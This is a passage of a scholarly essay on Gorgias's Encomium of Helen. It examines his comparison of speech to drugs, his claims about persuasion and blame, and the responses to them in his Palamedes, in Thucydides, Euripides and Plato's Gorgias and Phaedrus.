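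The list has some merit, because being taught and being fooled may feel exactly alike at the moment a person changes her mind. In both cases, a new view has replaced the old one and seems true. If Gorgias is describing what happens in the soul at that moment, he has no reason to class Anaxagoras separately from a dishonest prosecutor.

Afterwards, however, a hearer can test some of the astronomers' claims but not others. Someone who has heard Anaxagoras on the moon can go outside on several nights and see that its bright side always faces the sun. This gives her a reason for her belief that doesn't depend on how well he spoke. She cannot check the size of the sun this way, so she still relies on him for that. Jurors who convict a man are worse off still, because they have voted and gone home before anything can come to light. Gorgias's examples support him best where checking is impossible,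 but he treats that as the ordinary case.

### The proportion in section 14

Section 14 states the comparison with drugs as a proportion of the kind that Greek mathematicians used. Even the word for the ratio is *logos*, so that Gorgias literally says speech and drugs have the same *logos*:

**power of speech : order of the soul = order of drugs : nature of the body**

"Order" here translates *taxis*, an arrangement. For the soul it is the condition that speech disturbs or settles. For drugs, Spatharas takes it to mean something like a prescription. Gorgias then names effects on both sides without pairing them off. Lining them up gives the following:

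| | Drugs and the body | Speech and the soul |
|---|---|---|
| Various particular effects | Different drugs draw out different humours | Different speeches cause pain, delight, fear or boldness |
| Benefit | Some drugs end disease | Section 14 names no cure; in section 8 speech stops fear and removes grief |
| Harm | Some drugs end life | Some speeches drug and bewitch the soul with "a kind of evil persuasion" |

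Doctors who accepted the theory of humours recognised four bodily fluids (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile) and thought that a person was healthy when they were in balance. On this theory, a drug works by removing an excess of one fluid, whatever the patient thinks of it. Gorgias may have learned the idea from his brother, a physician. The word "humours" in this passage is an editor's correction, though Spatharas finds it plausible.

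Gorgias's contemporary Antiphon also thought that words could treat people. According to an ancient report that Spatharas quotes, Antiphon worked out a method for relieving distress, took a room near the marketplace in Corinth and advertised that he could treat the unhappy by talking. He asked them what was causing their trouble and then consoled them. Later he decided that the work was beneath him and took up rhetoric.

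Barnes finds a deeper connection between Gorgias and the medical writers. In their treatises, an outside cause produces a visible symptom through processes in the body that nobody can see. Gorgias gives the soul the same role. Speech sets off a hidden process in it that leads to tears, flight or a voyage to Troy. This was a fairly new use of the word *psyche*, which had earlier meant the smoky thing that leaves the body at death.

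In his 1962 study of the speech, Segal took the comparison as hopeful, since it suggests that a speaker can treat the soul as methodically as a doctor treats the body. Spatharas objects that this reading overlooks the fact that *pharmakon* can mean poison as well as remedy, a double meaning that Jacques Derrida made famous in his reading of Plato. Gorgias's verb for drugging the soul, near the end of his list of the effects of speech in section 14, comes from the same word. Spatharas is right about the emphasis, because the poisonous effect is the one that bears most on Helen.

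### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

Much of the comparison is sound. Different speeches have different effects, the same skill can help or harm, and training makes it easier to produce a particular effect. A speech can also keep affecting a listener after the speaker has left, and she may be unable to say what moved her. But a drug can fail because it is weak or the patient is strong, so the comparison allows for speeches that fail too. This is a problem for Gorgias, because if speech is like drugs in general, it is only sometimes strong enough to excuse anyone.

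The comparison fails first because a listener has to understand a speech to be persuaded by it. In the *Odyssey*, Helen, home again in Sparta, slips a drug into her guests' wine. Homer says that a man who drank it would shed no tears that day, even if he saw his own son killed. The drug works even if the guests don't know it is there. Paris's speech would not have persuaded Helen if he had made it in a language she didn't know.

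Gorgias has a partial answer. Chants and rhythms please people who don't follow the words, and Futter observes that the pleasure of an incantation doesn't depend on any particular thought. Gorgias's own rhyming clauses work on the ear in this way. But Helen could not have learned from rhythm alone where the ship was going. She had to understand what Paris was saying, and she could then compare it with other things she knew, such as what she had heard of Trojans, whereas a stomach can't compare a drug with anything. Speech that depends on being understood can therefore fail because the listener understands it, and Gorgias's proportion doesn't account for this.

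A hearer can also answer back. Antiphon's treatment in Corinth depended on this, since he had to ask his patients what was wrong. In *Gorgias and the Socratic Principle Nemo Sua Sponte Peccat*, Calogero (1957) argues that persuasion had been the democrats' alternative to a tyrant's force, but that with Gorgias it becomes the tool of a new tyranny until dialogue checks it. He is thinking of Socrates, who stopped speakers and asked them what they meant.

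Gorgias could reply that an answer is only more speech. A man made ill by one drug and cured by another has been under the influence of drugs the whole time, and the philosophers' debates in section 13 could be seen as a rapid exchange of doses. This reply has some force, because people do sometimes win arguments by being quick. But an antidote works whatever the patient thinks of the poison. If Paris tells Helen that Menelaus is dead and a friend then tells her he is alive, the friend's words help because they give her a reason to reject what Paris said. She may also ask for proof, which the friend would then need to provide.

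How much these differences help Helen's accusers depends on her situation. An Athenian juror heard long speeches in a crowd and could not question the speakers, so he was more like the patient than a companion of Socrates was. Drake goes further and treats the effects that Gorgias describes as diseases that take away a person's agency, temporarily or permanently. A speech that did that would stop its hearer from wanting to ask questions, and "drug" seems a fair word for it. Gorgias does not say whether Paris had such a speech.

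### Pleasure, emotion and illusion

Scholars who take the drug comparison seriously have tried to explain how words produce their effect in the soul. The interpretation that Futter calls orthodox comes from Segal's article, *Gorgias and the Psychology of the Logos*. Segal finds two stages in Gorgias's account. The hearer first feels pleasure or pain at the words, passively, as one enjoys music. This opens the way for an active emotion such as fear, pity or love, which moves the hearer to act. On this reading, Paris's words charmed Helen, which opened her to desire, and she went to the ship because of that desire.

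Futter grants that this explains how a speech might get somebody to do something, but he objects that it leaves out belief. He distinguishes belief-persuasion from action-persuasion, and thinks Segal describes only the latter. Yet Gorgias says repeatedly that speech changes *doxa*, and the astronomers' audience in section 13 isn't moved to act. The *Encomium* itself, if it succeeds, persuades its hearers that Helen is innocent without requiring them to do anything further.

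This objection seems correct, but Futter agrees with Segal that speech works by pleasure and emotion, so he has to explain how pleasure could make something seem true. He suggests that speech creates an illusion about value, much as the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer drawing make two equal lines look unequal. On his account, the sound and balance of the prose put the hearer in a good mood, and in a good mood everything looks better, including one's own face in the mirror. Emotion then affects how particular things appear within that mood.

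Futter's best example is pity. He thinks that Gorgias's talk of force and compulsion makes the hearer pity Helen, and that this pity makes the hearer see her as a victim. We usually suppose the reverse, that a juror pities a woman because he sees that she is a victim. On Futter's reading, the hearer is only projecting a feeling but believes he has reached a judgement.

This leaves out reasoning, as Futter recognises. Gorgias promises some reasoning at the start of the speech, then lists causes and deals with them in turn. Calogero argued that the great lord of section 8 includes "the persuasive force of reason" along with poetry and magic. Futter quotes him and tries to show how the same mechanism could produce both kinds of persuasion. When we hear that Brutus is taller than Julius and Julius taller than Anthony, the conclusion that Brutus is taller than Anthony seems to fit. When somebody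 argues that a theory is true because it is possible, we feel a gap. Futter proposes that this sense of fit is related to our sense that a painting is well composed. A speaker skilled enough to produce it can make a bad argument feel like a good one.

Futter has some evidence that Gorgias would have agreed. Gorgias lists the philosophers alongside the court speakers, and earlier philosophers had used *ananke*, the word for compulsion, to mark a conclusion that follows from its premises. Gorgias may have seen the same kind of necessity in both. The evidence is thin, though, because Gorgias never discusses logical inference by itself, and the account of the feeling of fit is Futter's own.

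Even if proofs do persuade by a feeling, it doesn't follow that proof and charm mould the soul alike. The feeling of fit can be corrected, whereas the lines in the drawing still look unequal after one has measured them. A bad argument usually stops seeming good when somebody points out the gap, and a good one survives the inspection. Pity lies somewhere between the two, since a juror may learn that the weeping defendant is a practised liar and still feel sorry for him. If there is a line between informing and overpowering, it seems more promising to draw it by whether a feeling can be corrected than by whether there is a feeling at all. That would put some emotional speeches on the harmless side and some clever arguments on the other.

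### Willing slaves

Gorgias says in section 12 that persuasion compels. In Plato's *Philebus* (58a-b), a young man called Protarchus reports Gorgias's saying that persuasion makes all things subject to itself "not by force, but by their free will" (Harold Fowler's translation, 1925), which seems to mean the opposite. "Subject" is mild for the Greek, which means "slaves". Calogero compares the saying with Plato's *Gorgias* (452d-e), where Gorgias boasts that a man who can persuade a crowd will have the doctor as his slave and the businessman earning money for him. Plato wrote both passages, so they are not independent evidence. But the saying is striking enough to be genuine, and most scholars who discuss it try to reconcile it with the *Encomium*.

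Segal thought that Plato was exaggerating. Spatharas emphasizes the word "slaves" and argues that only persuasion is as effective as violence, and that its victims' willingness doesn't make it gentle. Łapiński reports that W. J. Verdenius explained this willingness by pleasure, since people who enjoy a speech don't mind being mastered by it. That explanation works for a delighted crowd in court, but less well for the speeches in section 14 that cause pain or fear, which can be just as persuasive.

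Futter's distinction between two kinds of persuasion gives a neater solution. Gorgias's speaker compels people to change what they take to be true or good, and they then willingly do what he wants because they now want it too. For example, an assembly that a speaker has frightened about an enemy fleet votes freely for new ships.

The Greek of section 12 doesn't draw this distinction. In Kennedy's translation, speech compels the soul "to believe the things said", and in Barnes's it compels the soul to obey them. Both are correct, because the verb *peithesthai* covers believing, trusting and obeying. Gorgias also mentions approval of "the things done", and approval lies somewhere between having a belief and acting on it. So Futter's distinction makes sense of the two sayings together, but Gorgias probably didn't have it in mind.

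Futter's reading also creates a problem for the defence. A woman whom an abductor carries to his ship does not act at all, but on this reading a persuaded Helen walks on board because she wants to, and only her beliefs were compelled. So even if she could not doubt what Paris told her, whether she is to blame depends on what he told her, as it does under the deception excuse.

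## Limits on speech in Gorgias's other works and in Athenian debate

Gorgias also wrote a speech for an innocent man whose words do not save him. In the *Defence of Palamedes*, a clever Greek in Agamemnon's army answers Odysseus, who has accused him of selling the camp to the Trojans. In the usual story, Odysseus framed Palamedes with a forged letter and planted gold, and the Greeks executed him. Gorgias leaves out the letter and the gold, but his audience would have known that Palamedes was telling the truth and would lose.

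### An innocent man before his judges

Palamedes argues that he could not have committed the treason even if he had wanted to, and would not have wanted to even if he could. He would have had to meet the enemy, exchange pledges, take payment and let an army into the camp. He and the Trojans had no common language, so they would have needed an interpreter, who would now be a witness. One man could not have carried enough money to pay for such a crime, and several carriers would have meant several witnesses. He could not have let an army in unseen, because guards manned the walls and everyone in the open-air camp could see everyone else.

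Bermúdez, in *Truth and falsehood for non-representationalists*, points out that this argument is easier to make than the one in the *Encomium*. Gorgias has to deal with every possible cause of Helen's voyage to clear her, but he can clear Palamedes by showing that one step of the treason was impossible, because the treason required every step. Bermúdez concludes that Gorgias aims to show that the charge is impossible, not merely unlikely. That fits most of the speech, but Palamedes also argues from likelihood when he says it isn't plausible that anyone would take a small sum for so great a service.

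Near the end, in section 35, Palamedes admits that his arguments may not be enough. If speeches could make the truth about deeds plain to listeners, he says, the verdict would already be easy. Since they can't, he asks the judges to keep him alive and take more time. Yet he has promised to teach them the truth without deceiving them, and has refused to beg for pity, which he says is useful before a crowd. Bermúdez explains that although words cannot display the truth, Palamedes can teach it by exposing contradictions in the accusation and reminding the judges of what they have seen of his life. Palamedes's contrast between teaching and begging for pity is close to a distinction between informing people and overpowering them, which Gorgias doesn't make when he lists kinds of speech in the *Encomium*.

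A defender of the *Encomium* could say that Gorgias claims only that speech compels the souls it persuades, and that Palamedes persuades no one. But this reading makes the claim much weaker. When two speakers compete in a trial, calling the winner's speech irresistible afterwards doesn't show that nobody could have resisted it.

Two remarks in the *Palamedes* undermine Helen's defence more seriously. In section 14, Palamedes asks whether he could have made himself ruler of the Trojans by persuasion or by force. He answers that they would not have wanted to be persuaded and that he could not have forced them. He treats persuasion and force as alternatives, as most Greeks did, and takes persuasion to depend on the listeners' willingness.

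In section 36 of the *Defense of Palamedes*, Palamedes tells the judges that if they kill him unjustly, they will bear the blame, not his accuser, because the decision is in their power. The *Encomium* takes the opposite view, blaming the persuader and clearing the person persuaded. Palamedes has an obvious reason to frighten his judges, so Gorgias may not have believed this argument. The two verdicts could also both be right, because Palamedes warned his judges and, as far as Gorgias tells us, nobody warned Helen about Paris. Palamedes told the judges that they had only opinion to go on and asked them to wait, so they can't claim that they had no reason to doubt Odysseus.

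### Knowledge as a protection against speech

Palamedes asks Odysseus whether he is accusing him from knowledge or from opinion. In *Gorgias on Knowledge and the Powerlessness of Logos*, Wilburn (2023) takes this question, together with the remarks on opinion in section 11 of the *Encomium*, as evidence that Gorgias set two limits on speech. Speech can change what people believe, but it can't take away knowledge they have or give them knowledge they lack. Wilburn thinks that Gorgias relied on an everyday Greek view in which knowledge comes mainly from seeing. Odysseus's speech can't sway Palamedes, who knows what he has and hasn't done, but it can sway the judges, who can't look into his past.

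Other Greek writers say similar things. Antisthenes, reputedly a pupil of Gorgias, wrote a speech in which Ajax and Odysseus compete for the armour of the dead Achilles. Ajax wishes the judges had been at the fighting, because then he could keep silent and Odysseus would have nothing to say. Isocrates, writing as if he were on trial for his speeches, thinks himself luckier than most defendants because he can read out the offending words, so the jurors will know what he said instead of guessing. Isocrates's case seems to be an exception to Wilburn's second limit, as Wilburn recognises.

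Section 22 of the *Palamedes* is a harder case for Wilburn. It allows three ways in which Odysseus might know of the treason: he saw it, he took part in it, or he heard about it from someone who did. The third would be knowledge through speech. Wilburn replies that Gorgias is using "know" loosely, because Palamedes at once demands that any such informant come forward, and says only that this would make the charge more trustworthy. The reply is reasonable for that passage, but Wilburn also cites the *Encomium*'s remark that telling people what they know brings no delight, and takes it to mean that the audience knows Helen's story. They could have learned it only from poets and other storytellers. So Gorgias probably had no strict rule that knowledge requires seeing, even if he thought seeing was the best source of it.

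Wilburn applies his account to Helen, citing her speech to Priam in the *Iliad*, where she wishes she had died before following Paris. On his account, Paris could not have talked her into leaving if she had known what would follow. This seems right, but the account also counts against her. She knew that she had a husband and a daughter, and that Paris was a guest in the house. If speech cannot undo knowledge, she still knew all this when Paris persuaded her. His speech might excuse her for causing a war she couldn't foresee, but it is much harder to see how it could excuse her for deserting Menelaus.

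Knowledge also protects people less than Wilburn's limits might suggest. The soldiers in Gorgias's discussion of love know an enemy army is there because they see it, and they run anyway. If Paris's speech worked by arousing desire, Helen could have known exactly what she was doing to Menelaus and still have felt unable to stay. Her excuse would then have to be compulsion, since she would not have been deceived.

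### Can words carry anything at all?

In *On Not Being*, Gorgias argues that nothing is, that if anything is it cannot be known, and that if anyone knows it he cannot tell anyone else. The original is lost, but two summaries survive, one by Sextus Empiricus, a sceptical philosopher of the Roman period, and one by an anonymous author, preserved among Aristotle's works. Most scholars now prefer the anonymous summary because its language is closer to Gorgias's time, although its text is badly damaged. Rodriguez (2019), in *Untying the Gorgianic 'Not'*, cites a note by one of its copyists: "no one should blame me; I just copy what I see."

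As Barnes explains, Gorgias is turning the philosophy of Parmenides and his followers upside down. They held that what is not is unreal, unthinkable and unsayable, and he argues the same about what is. For the power of speech, the claim that matters is that knowledge cannot be communicated. The argument in the two summaries runs roughly as follows:

1. Eyes take in colours and ears take in sounds, and neither can do the other's work.
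2. A speaker utters words, not colours or things.
3. So a listener who has not seen a colour receives a word for it and not the colour.
4. Even if the word gave him some idea, it would not be the speaker's idea, because two people never perceive exactly the same thing, and neither does one person at different times.

Sextus adds that words arise from our contact with things, as the word for a flavour comes from tasting it. Words are therefore explained by things and don't reveal them. García Peña, in *Una lectura filosófica de la Defensa de Palamedes*, uses this part of *On Not Being* to interpret the *Palamedes*, where the defendant can describe what he did but cannot show his judges the actions themselves.

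If words convey nothing, it is puzzling that they can rule the soul. Alexander Mourelatos suggested, and Bermúdez agrees, that for Gorgias words don't describe things but set off the reactions that the things would cause, so a tragic speech makes people weep as a real disaster would. Barnes objects that Sextus, in his summary, says only that things give rise to words, not that words then act on us as things do. He thinks Gorgias explains in the *Encomium* how words act on us, by giving speech its own way into the soul through opinion. In both interpretations, speech can move people without informing them, which makes Paris's words look more like a drug. But in Palamedes' argument about the interpreter, Gorgias assumes that people cannot conspire unless they understand each other.

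Gorgias may not have believed the argument. Barnes thinks he meant it ironically, since he uses speech to communicate that speech cannot communicate. Anyone who has understood the argument has some evidence that its conclusion is false. It still raises a real difficulty, because it is hard to explain how a sound comes to refer to a thing.

Many scholars have nevertheless read Gorgias as a radical sceptic. W. K. C. Guthrie, whom Wilburn quotes, wrote that for Gorgias "there can be belief, but never knowledge". Fountoulakis and Simos (2026) argue in *Gorgias' Rhetorical Thought* that Gorgias's attack on being and knowledge rules out stable truth and so makes rhetoric the main way people deal with the world.

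The effect of these readings on Helen's defence depends on how far the scepticism goes. If truths exist but nobody can know them, her ignorance was not her fault, and nothing she could have learned would have made her safe from Paris. Everyone else has the same excuse, including the people who condemn her. If there is no truth beyond what people think, the deception excuse fails, because Paris cannot have told her anything false, and Gorgias would have to rely entirely on compulsion. He also could not keep his promise, made at the start of the *Encomium*, to show that her accusers are lying.

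The speeches support a milder view. Palamedes says he clearly knows he is innocent, and the *Encomium* is compatible with some people knowing some things. Gorgias could have written these speeches as a showman, without meaning them, but the same is true of *On Not Being*.

### The wiser spectator

Plutarch, writing about five centuries later, reports that Gorgias called tragedy a deception in which the deceiver is more just than someone who does not deceive, and the deceived is wiser than someone who is not deceived. Plutarch explains that the playwright is more just because he has done what he promised, and the spectator is wiser because a mind with any feeling for language is easily carried away by it.

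Grethlein notes in *The Ancient Aesthetics of Deception* that the original context of the remark is lost. He also distinguishes deception from aesthetic illusion, both possible meanings of the Greek word *apate*. Deception makes people believe something false, while in aesthetic illusion they are absorbed in a story but remain partly aware that it is a performance. Gorgias's remark is a paradox because he uses the word for deception to describe what happens in a theatre.

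The remark fits badly with the idea that hearers are passive. A drug works whether or not the patient is clever, but Gorgias thinks that a dull spectator misses what a clever one feels. The spectator also came to be deceived and can leave, whereas Helen had not agreed to be deceived. In *Gorgias of Leontini and Plato's Gorgias* (2024), a chapter in a volume edited by J. Clerk Shaw, Wilburn treats the deception of tragedy as one form of the deceptive power of speech in general. But the spectator's awareness makes a moral difference. If Paris lied, he was not a just deceiver, because Helen didn't know he was deceiving her.

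### Cleon, Diodotus and the blame for bad decisions

Athenian politicians also argued about what speeches do to listeners. In 427 BC, the year of Gorgias's embassy, Athens put down a revolt by Mytilene, an allied city on the island of Lesbos. The Assembly voted to kill all the city's men and enslave the women and children. The next day many citizens regretted this, and the Assembly met again. In his *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides gives speeches to Cleon, who wanted to keep the sentence, and Diodotus, who wanted to revoke it. Thucydides admitted that the speeches in his history were partly his own work, and *The Mytilene Debate* (2002) cites a scholar's complaint that readers usually can't tell what he reported from what he reconstructed. The two speeches are better evidence of how Athenians could think about persuasion than of what Cleon and Diodotus said.

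Cleon calls the Athenians "spectators of words". He says they judge future plans by how well someone recommends them, and trust what they hear over what they have seen. He compares them to people watching a sophist perform. Cleon agrees with Gorgias that skilful speech delights and misleads a crowd, but he blames the crowd because he thinks this is a bad habit they could give up. Wilburn cites the passage to show that Greeks thought seeing more reliable than hearing. The passage also counts against Wilburn's claim that speech can't undo what people have seen for themselves, since Cleon says it does so in Athens.

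In Thucydides' version, Diodotus begins his reply by saying that haste and passion are the two things most opposed to good counsel. He defends speech as the only way to examine an uncertain future, and says Athenians have become so suspicious of clever speakers that even an honest adviser has to deceive them to be believed. He also argues that a wise city doesn't punish or disgrace a man whose advice turns out badly.

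Diodotus complains that speakers are "responsible advisers" while the citizens are "irresponsible listeners". Any citizen could prosecute the proposer of a decree for breaking the law or harming the city, but nobody could prosecute the voters. Diodotus says the citizens would judge more carefully if those who followed bad advice suffered along with those who gave it. Instead, when a policy fails, they punish only the man who persuaded them, although they shared his mistake.

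The Athenians blamed the speaker rather than the listeners, as Gorgias does in the *Encomium*, and Diodotus objects that this makes people listen badly. His objection doesn't by itself refute Gorgias, because punishing listeners might make them more careful even if they didn't deserve it. But if the prospect of punishment makes listeners harder to mislead, speech is not like physical force, since threatening Helen with punishment would not have helped her fight off an abductor.

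Diodotus won by a few votes, and a ship carrying the new decision reached Mytilene just in time to prevent the executions. The reversal can support Gorgias's claim that opinion is easy to change. But the Athenians had begun to regret the sentence before Cleon and Diodotus spoke, so Diodotus's speech alone does not explain the reversal.

### Helen and Hecuba in Euripides

Euripides staged the *Trojan Women* in 415 BC, together with a play about Palamedes that is now lost. The *Encomium* may be earlier or later than these plays. In the *Trojan Women*, Troy has fallen, and Menelaus has come to take Helen home and kill her. Helen asks to defend herself. Hecuba, the queen of Troy and mother of Paris, urges Menelaus to let Helen speak, as long as she herself can reply.

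Besides blaming Hecuba and Menelaus, Helen argues that Aphrodite promised her to Paris as a bribe when he judged a beauty contest among three goddesses. She says that even Zeus is Aphrodite's slave, so people should forgive a woman for giving in. This is Gorgias's principle that the weaker cannot stop the stronger. Helen never says that Paris persuaded her. Instead, the chorus treats Helen as the dangerous speaker and asks Hecuba to destroy Helen's persuasion (*peitho*), because she speaks well and has done wrong.

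Hecuba replies that no goddess was involved. She says that Paris was handsome, that Helen's own mind became Aphrodite when she saw him, and that people call their own folly Aphrodite. She adds that Helen wanted Trojan gold, and asks which of the Spartans heard Helen scream if Paris took her by force. Gorgias and Hecuba agree that Helen saw a beautiful man and desired him, but Gorgias treats the desire as something that happened to her, while Hecuba treats it as part of her character.

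Hecuba's question about the scream is a good reply to a claim of force, but it doesn't answer Gorgias's claim about persuasion, because if Paris had persuaded Helen, she would have had no wish to scream. Her point about the gold is more useful against Gorgias, because if Helen already wanted to be rich, Paris may only have had to tell her where she could find wealth.

Menelaus accepts that Helen left willingly and says that she will die in Greece. Hecuba begs him not to travel on the same ship as Helen, and the audience knew from the *Odyssey* that he would take Helen back as his wife. So Hecuba convinces Menelaus that Helen is guilty, but he doesn't carry out the punishment Hecuba wants. In the *Encomium*, by contrast, Gorgias treats a soul's agreement as if the deed would follow.

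### Blaming the orators for Sicily

In the same year, 415 BC, the Assembly voted to send a large fleet against Sicily. Alcibiades spoke for the expedition and Nicias against it. Thucydides says that most Athenians did not know the island's size or population, and that a passion for the voyage seized them all. His word for this passion is *eros*, the word Gorgias uses for love.

By 413 BC the Athenians had lost the fleet and the army. Thucydides writes at the start of his eighth book that people in Athens at first refused to believe even soldiers who had escaped. Then they turned on the orators who had promoted the expedition, as if they had not voted for it themselves, and on the soothsayers who had encouraged them.

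The Athenians were in effect making Helen's excuse, and Thucydides plainly doesn't accept it. Wilburn argues that Alcibiades could not have persuaded them if they had known how the expedition would end. That is probably true, but nobody could have known the outcome, and they didn't need to know it to vote against him. Nicias had told them how dangerous the plan was, and they could have asked about the size of Sicily before voting. An Athenian who heard both Nicias and Alcibiades and voted for the fleet has a weaker excuse than Helen would have if she had heard only Paris.

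## Plato's answer: teaching, flattery and medicine

Plato's *Gorgias*, written in the early fourth century BC, makes Gorgias a character. He is staying with Callicles, an ambitious young Athenian, and has just given a display of oratory. Socrates arrives too late for it and says he would rather ask questions. Wilburn cites an ancient story in which the real Gorgias read the dialogue and remarked that he had neither said nor heard any of it. Wilburn thinks this is misleading, because the character's views about the power of speech match those in Gorgias's surviving speeches. But Plato's Gorgias boasts of his power over audiences without arguing, as the *Encomium* does, that people under the power of speech are innocent. Plato's answer to the defence of Helen therefore has to come from what he says about persuasion in this dialogue and three others.

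### Two kinds of persuasion

Socrates begins by getting Gorgias to agree that rhetoric is a "producer of persuasion" and has no other business (453a; scholars cite Plato by the pages of a 1578 edition). He then points out that other arts persuade too. Someone who teaches arithmetic persuades pupils of facts about odd and even numbers. So Socrates needs to know what kind of persuasion an orator produces, and he argues as follows (454c-455a):

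1. Learning something differs from believing it, because a belief can be false and knowledge cannot.
2. Yet persuasion produces both the learner's knowledge and the believer's belief.
3. So there are two kinds of persuasion, one that gives knowledge and one that gives belief without knowledge.
4. Orators in courts and assemblies give belief without knowledge, since nobody could teach a crowd about such important matters in a short time.

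Plato has Gorgias accept every step of the argument. In the *Encomium*, the real Gorgias had listed astronomers, court speakers and philosophers as people whose speech moulds the soul. Plato still calls what both teachers and orators do persuasion, but he separates persuasion that gives the hearer knowledge from persuasion that gives only belief.

The division describes the results of speech but doesn't explain how speech produces them. It also doesn't show that an orator overpowers anyone, since a juror who believes a lying accuser may have been able to doubt him. To answer the *Encomium*, Plato also needs to explain what a pupil does in learning that a juror does not do in merely believing.

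Socrates finds a limit to the orator's power. Gorgias claims that an orator would be more convincing than a doctor about health, at least before a crowd. Socrates replies that "before a crowd" means "before the ignorant", because people who knew medicine would not find the orator more convincing (459a). So knowledge protects listeners, as it does in Gorgias's own speeches, but a speaker's knowledge doesn't help him with listeners who lack it. Socrates predicts that if he were on trial, he would be like a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children (521e-522a). If the doctor truthfully said that he had cut and starved the children for their health, they would only shout louder.

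### The patient and the jury

Gorgias's best example of what rhetoric can do comes from his brother's medical practice. He says he has often visited patients who refused to take medicine or submit to surgery, and has persuaded them when the doctor could not (456b). In this story speech and drugs are separate, and the patient can refuse the drug until a speech changes his mind. Even if Gorgias counted his own speech as the first drug, the patient had already resisted the doctor's speech, so the example shows at most that the better speaker was irresistible.

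The patient is also a difficulty for Plato. Gorgias is not a doctor and can't teach him why surgery will help, so the patient gains belief without knowledge. Yet that belief is true and may save his life. The persuasion is safe because someone who understands medicine has recommended the treatment. Gorgias then boasts that the same skill could get an orator appointed as public physician in place of a real doctor, which would remove this safeguard.

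In Plato's *Theaetetus*, a young mathematician suggests that knowledge is true judgement. Socrates replies with an example from the law courts (201a-c). Jurors who did not see a robbery can't learn what happened in the short time the water clock allows. A speaker may still persuade them of the truth, and they then give the right verdict without knowing that it is right. So true judgement and knowledge are different.

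Socrates gives two reasons why the jurors lack knowledge, and they don't fit together well. One is that the water clock limits the speeches, which suggests that a longer trial might teach the jurors what happened. But he also says that only an eyewitness can know such a thing, and then no trial could be long enough. On the second view, an honest witness and a liar both give the jury mere belief, although the honest witness gives them much better grounds for it. Plato allows that the jurors were rightly persuaded, but he doesn't say here what makes persuasion right when it falls short of teaching. Most decisions rest on evidence that supports a belief without giving knowledge, and Helen's would have too.

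### The boxing teacher

Right after boasting about the doctors, Gorgias defends his profession (456c-457c). If a trained boxer hits his father, he says, nobody should hate the trainer or expel him from the city. The trainer taught boxing for self-defence against enemies and wrongdoers, and the pupil misused it. In the same way, people should blame an orator who uses his skill unjustly, not his teacher.

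In the *Encomium*, Gorgias shifts the blame from Helen to the man who persuaded her, but with this argument he stops it from passing to the persuader's teacher. Suppose Gorgias had taught Paris. Helen would be innocent because Paris worked on her by speech, yet Paris would be guilty even though Gorgias had worked on him by speech. The two verdicts are compatible if Gorgias gave Paris only a skill, whereas Paris gave Helen a reason to leave. But that requires Gorgias to have done nothing to make his pupils want to misuse what he taught.

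Barney (2010), in *Gorgias' Defense*, argues that Plato undermines Gorgias's defence by placing it just after his boasts. Gorgias promises that a good speaker will have the doctor and the trainer as his slaves, then disclaims responsibility for pupils who act unjustly, which Barney compares to the fine print on an over-promoted drug. She also finds the comparison with boxing weak. Boxers who beat their parents are so rare that a trainer has no reason to expect one, but if the abuse of rhetoric were that rare, Gorgias would not need a defence. Nor is it enough that he gives pupils no new motive for wrongdoing. In the *Republic*, Socrates thinks it plainly wrong to return borrowed weapons to a friend who has gone mad, even though returning them gives the friend no new motive.

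Barney notes that the boxer who hits his father would have reminded Athenians of the *Clouds*. In that play a young man who has studied with Socrates beats his father and then proves by argument that he was right to do it. When he proposes to beat his mother as well, his father burns down Socrates's house.

Socrates attacks the defence in another way, by asking whether Gorgias's pupils must know what justice is. Gorgias says that he will teach any who don't. Socrates then argues that whoever has learned justice is just and never wishes to do wrong, so Gorgias's pupils could not be unjust. Gorgias's pupil Polus protests that his teacher agreed to teach justice only because he was ashamed to say otherwise. Barney thinks Gorgias also needed to say that he teaches it, because only a teacher who makes his pupils just could expect them to use rhetoric justly. On her reading, he wants rhetoric to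 be both a tool for making other people serve the speaker and an expertise in justice that serves the community. She calls these the manipulative and cooperative conceptions, and thinks Socrates refutes Gorgias by showing that he can't have both.

### Cooks in place of doctors

When Polus asks for Socrates's own view of rhetoric, he answers that it isn't an art at all. It is a knack for giving pleasure and a branch of flattery. Plato has him set out the idea "like a geometer", by matching four genuine arts with four imitations (464b-466a):

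| What it looks after | Genuine art | Flattering imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Gymnastic | Self-adornment |
| Body | Medicine | Cookery |
| Soul | Legislation | Sophistry |
| Soul | Justice | Rhetoric |

The part that concerns Gorgias is a proportion:

**cookery : medicine = rhetoric : justice**

Socrates makes two charges against the imitations, including rhetoric. He says their practitioners aim at what is pleasant without caring what is best, and can't explain the nature of what they offer or why it works. These failings are separate, since a doctor who sold only sweet medicines might understand them perfectly, and a kindly neighbour might cure a cough with a remedy she couldn't explain.

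Gorgias had also used a proportion between body and soul, but he matched speech with drugs, which can cure or kill. Plato matches medicine with justice and rhetoric with cookery. The comparison makes rhetoric seem both less respectable and less powerful, because a cook succeeds by pleasing people, not by compelling them to eat. Socrates says that a cook would beat a doctor in a contest before boys, or before men as foolish as boys, which implies that a sensible adult would choose the doctor.

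Later in the *Gorgias*, Socrates reverses the boast about slaves. He tells Callicles that everyone enjoys words that suit his own temper, so a man who wants influence with the Athenians has to become like them (513a-c). The flatterer serves desires that his audience already has. If Paris was a flatterer, he succeeded because Helen already wanted something he offered. Hecuba accuses Helen of this in the *Trojan Women*, and the charge makes Helen look more responsible than the *Encomium* does.

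But flattery explains only part of what orators do. Gorgias said that some speeches cause pain or fear. In the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue about love and speech-making, Plato credits the orator Thrasymachus with a talent for making crowds angry. Plato's comparison of orators to pastry cooks fits poorly with a speaker who terrifies the Assembly with news of an enemy fleet.

The comparison also has a gap. Socrates says that people can tell cookery from medicine because the soul oversees the body. If the body judged by its own enjoyment, it would confuse healthy food with tasty food (465c-d). But a speech works on the soul, and in this passage Socrates mentions nothing that oversees the soul. A soul that judges speeches by how much it enjoys them judges as badly as a body choosing its own diet. Plato needs some part of the soul that can judge independently of what the rest enjoys, and he argues for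 one in the *Republic*. Without it, Gorgias could accept the whole proportion and reply that Helen had only her soul to judge with, and that Paris had already charmed it.

### A doctor for the soul

In the *Phaedrus* Plato takes the comparison with medicine more seriously. He defines rhetoric there as "an art which leads the soul by means of words" (261a, trans. Fowler 1914), in private company as well as in the courts. This definition covers what Paris said to Helen, whereas in the *Gorgias* rhetoric had meant speaking to juries and other public gatherings. The Greek word for this leading of souls, *psychagogia*, could also mean calling up the spirits of the dead, so the definition is closer to Gorgias's remarks about magic than to a lesson in arithmetic.

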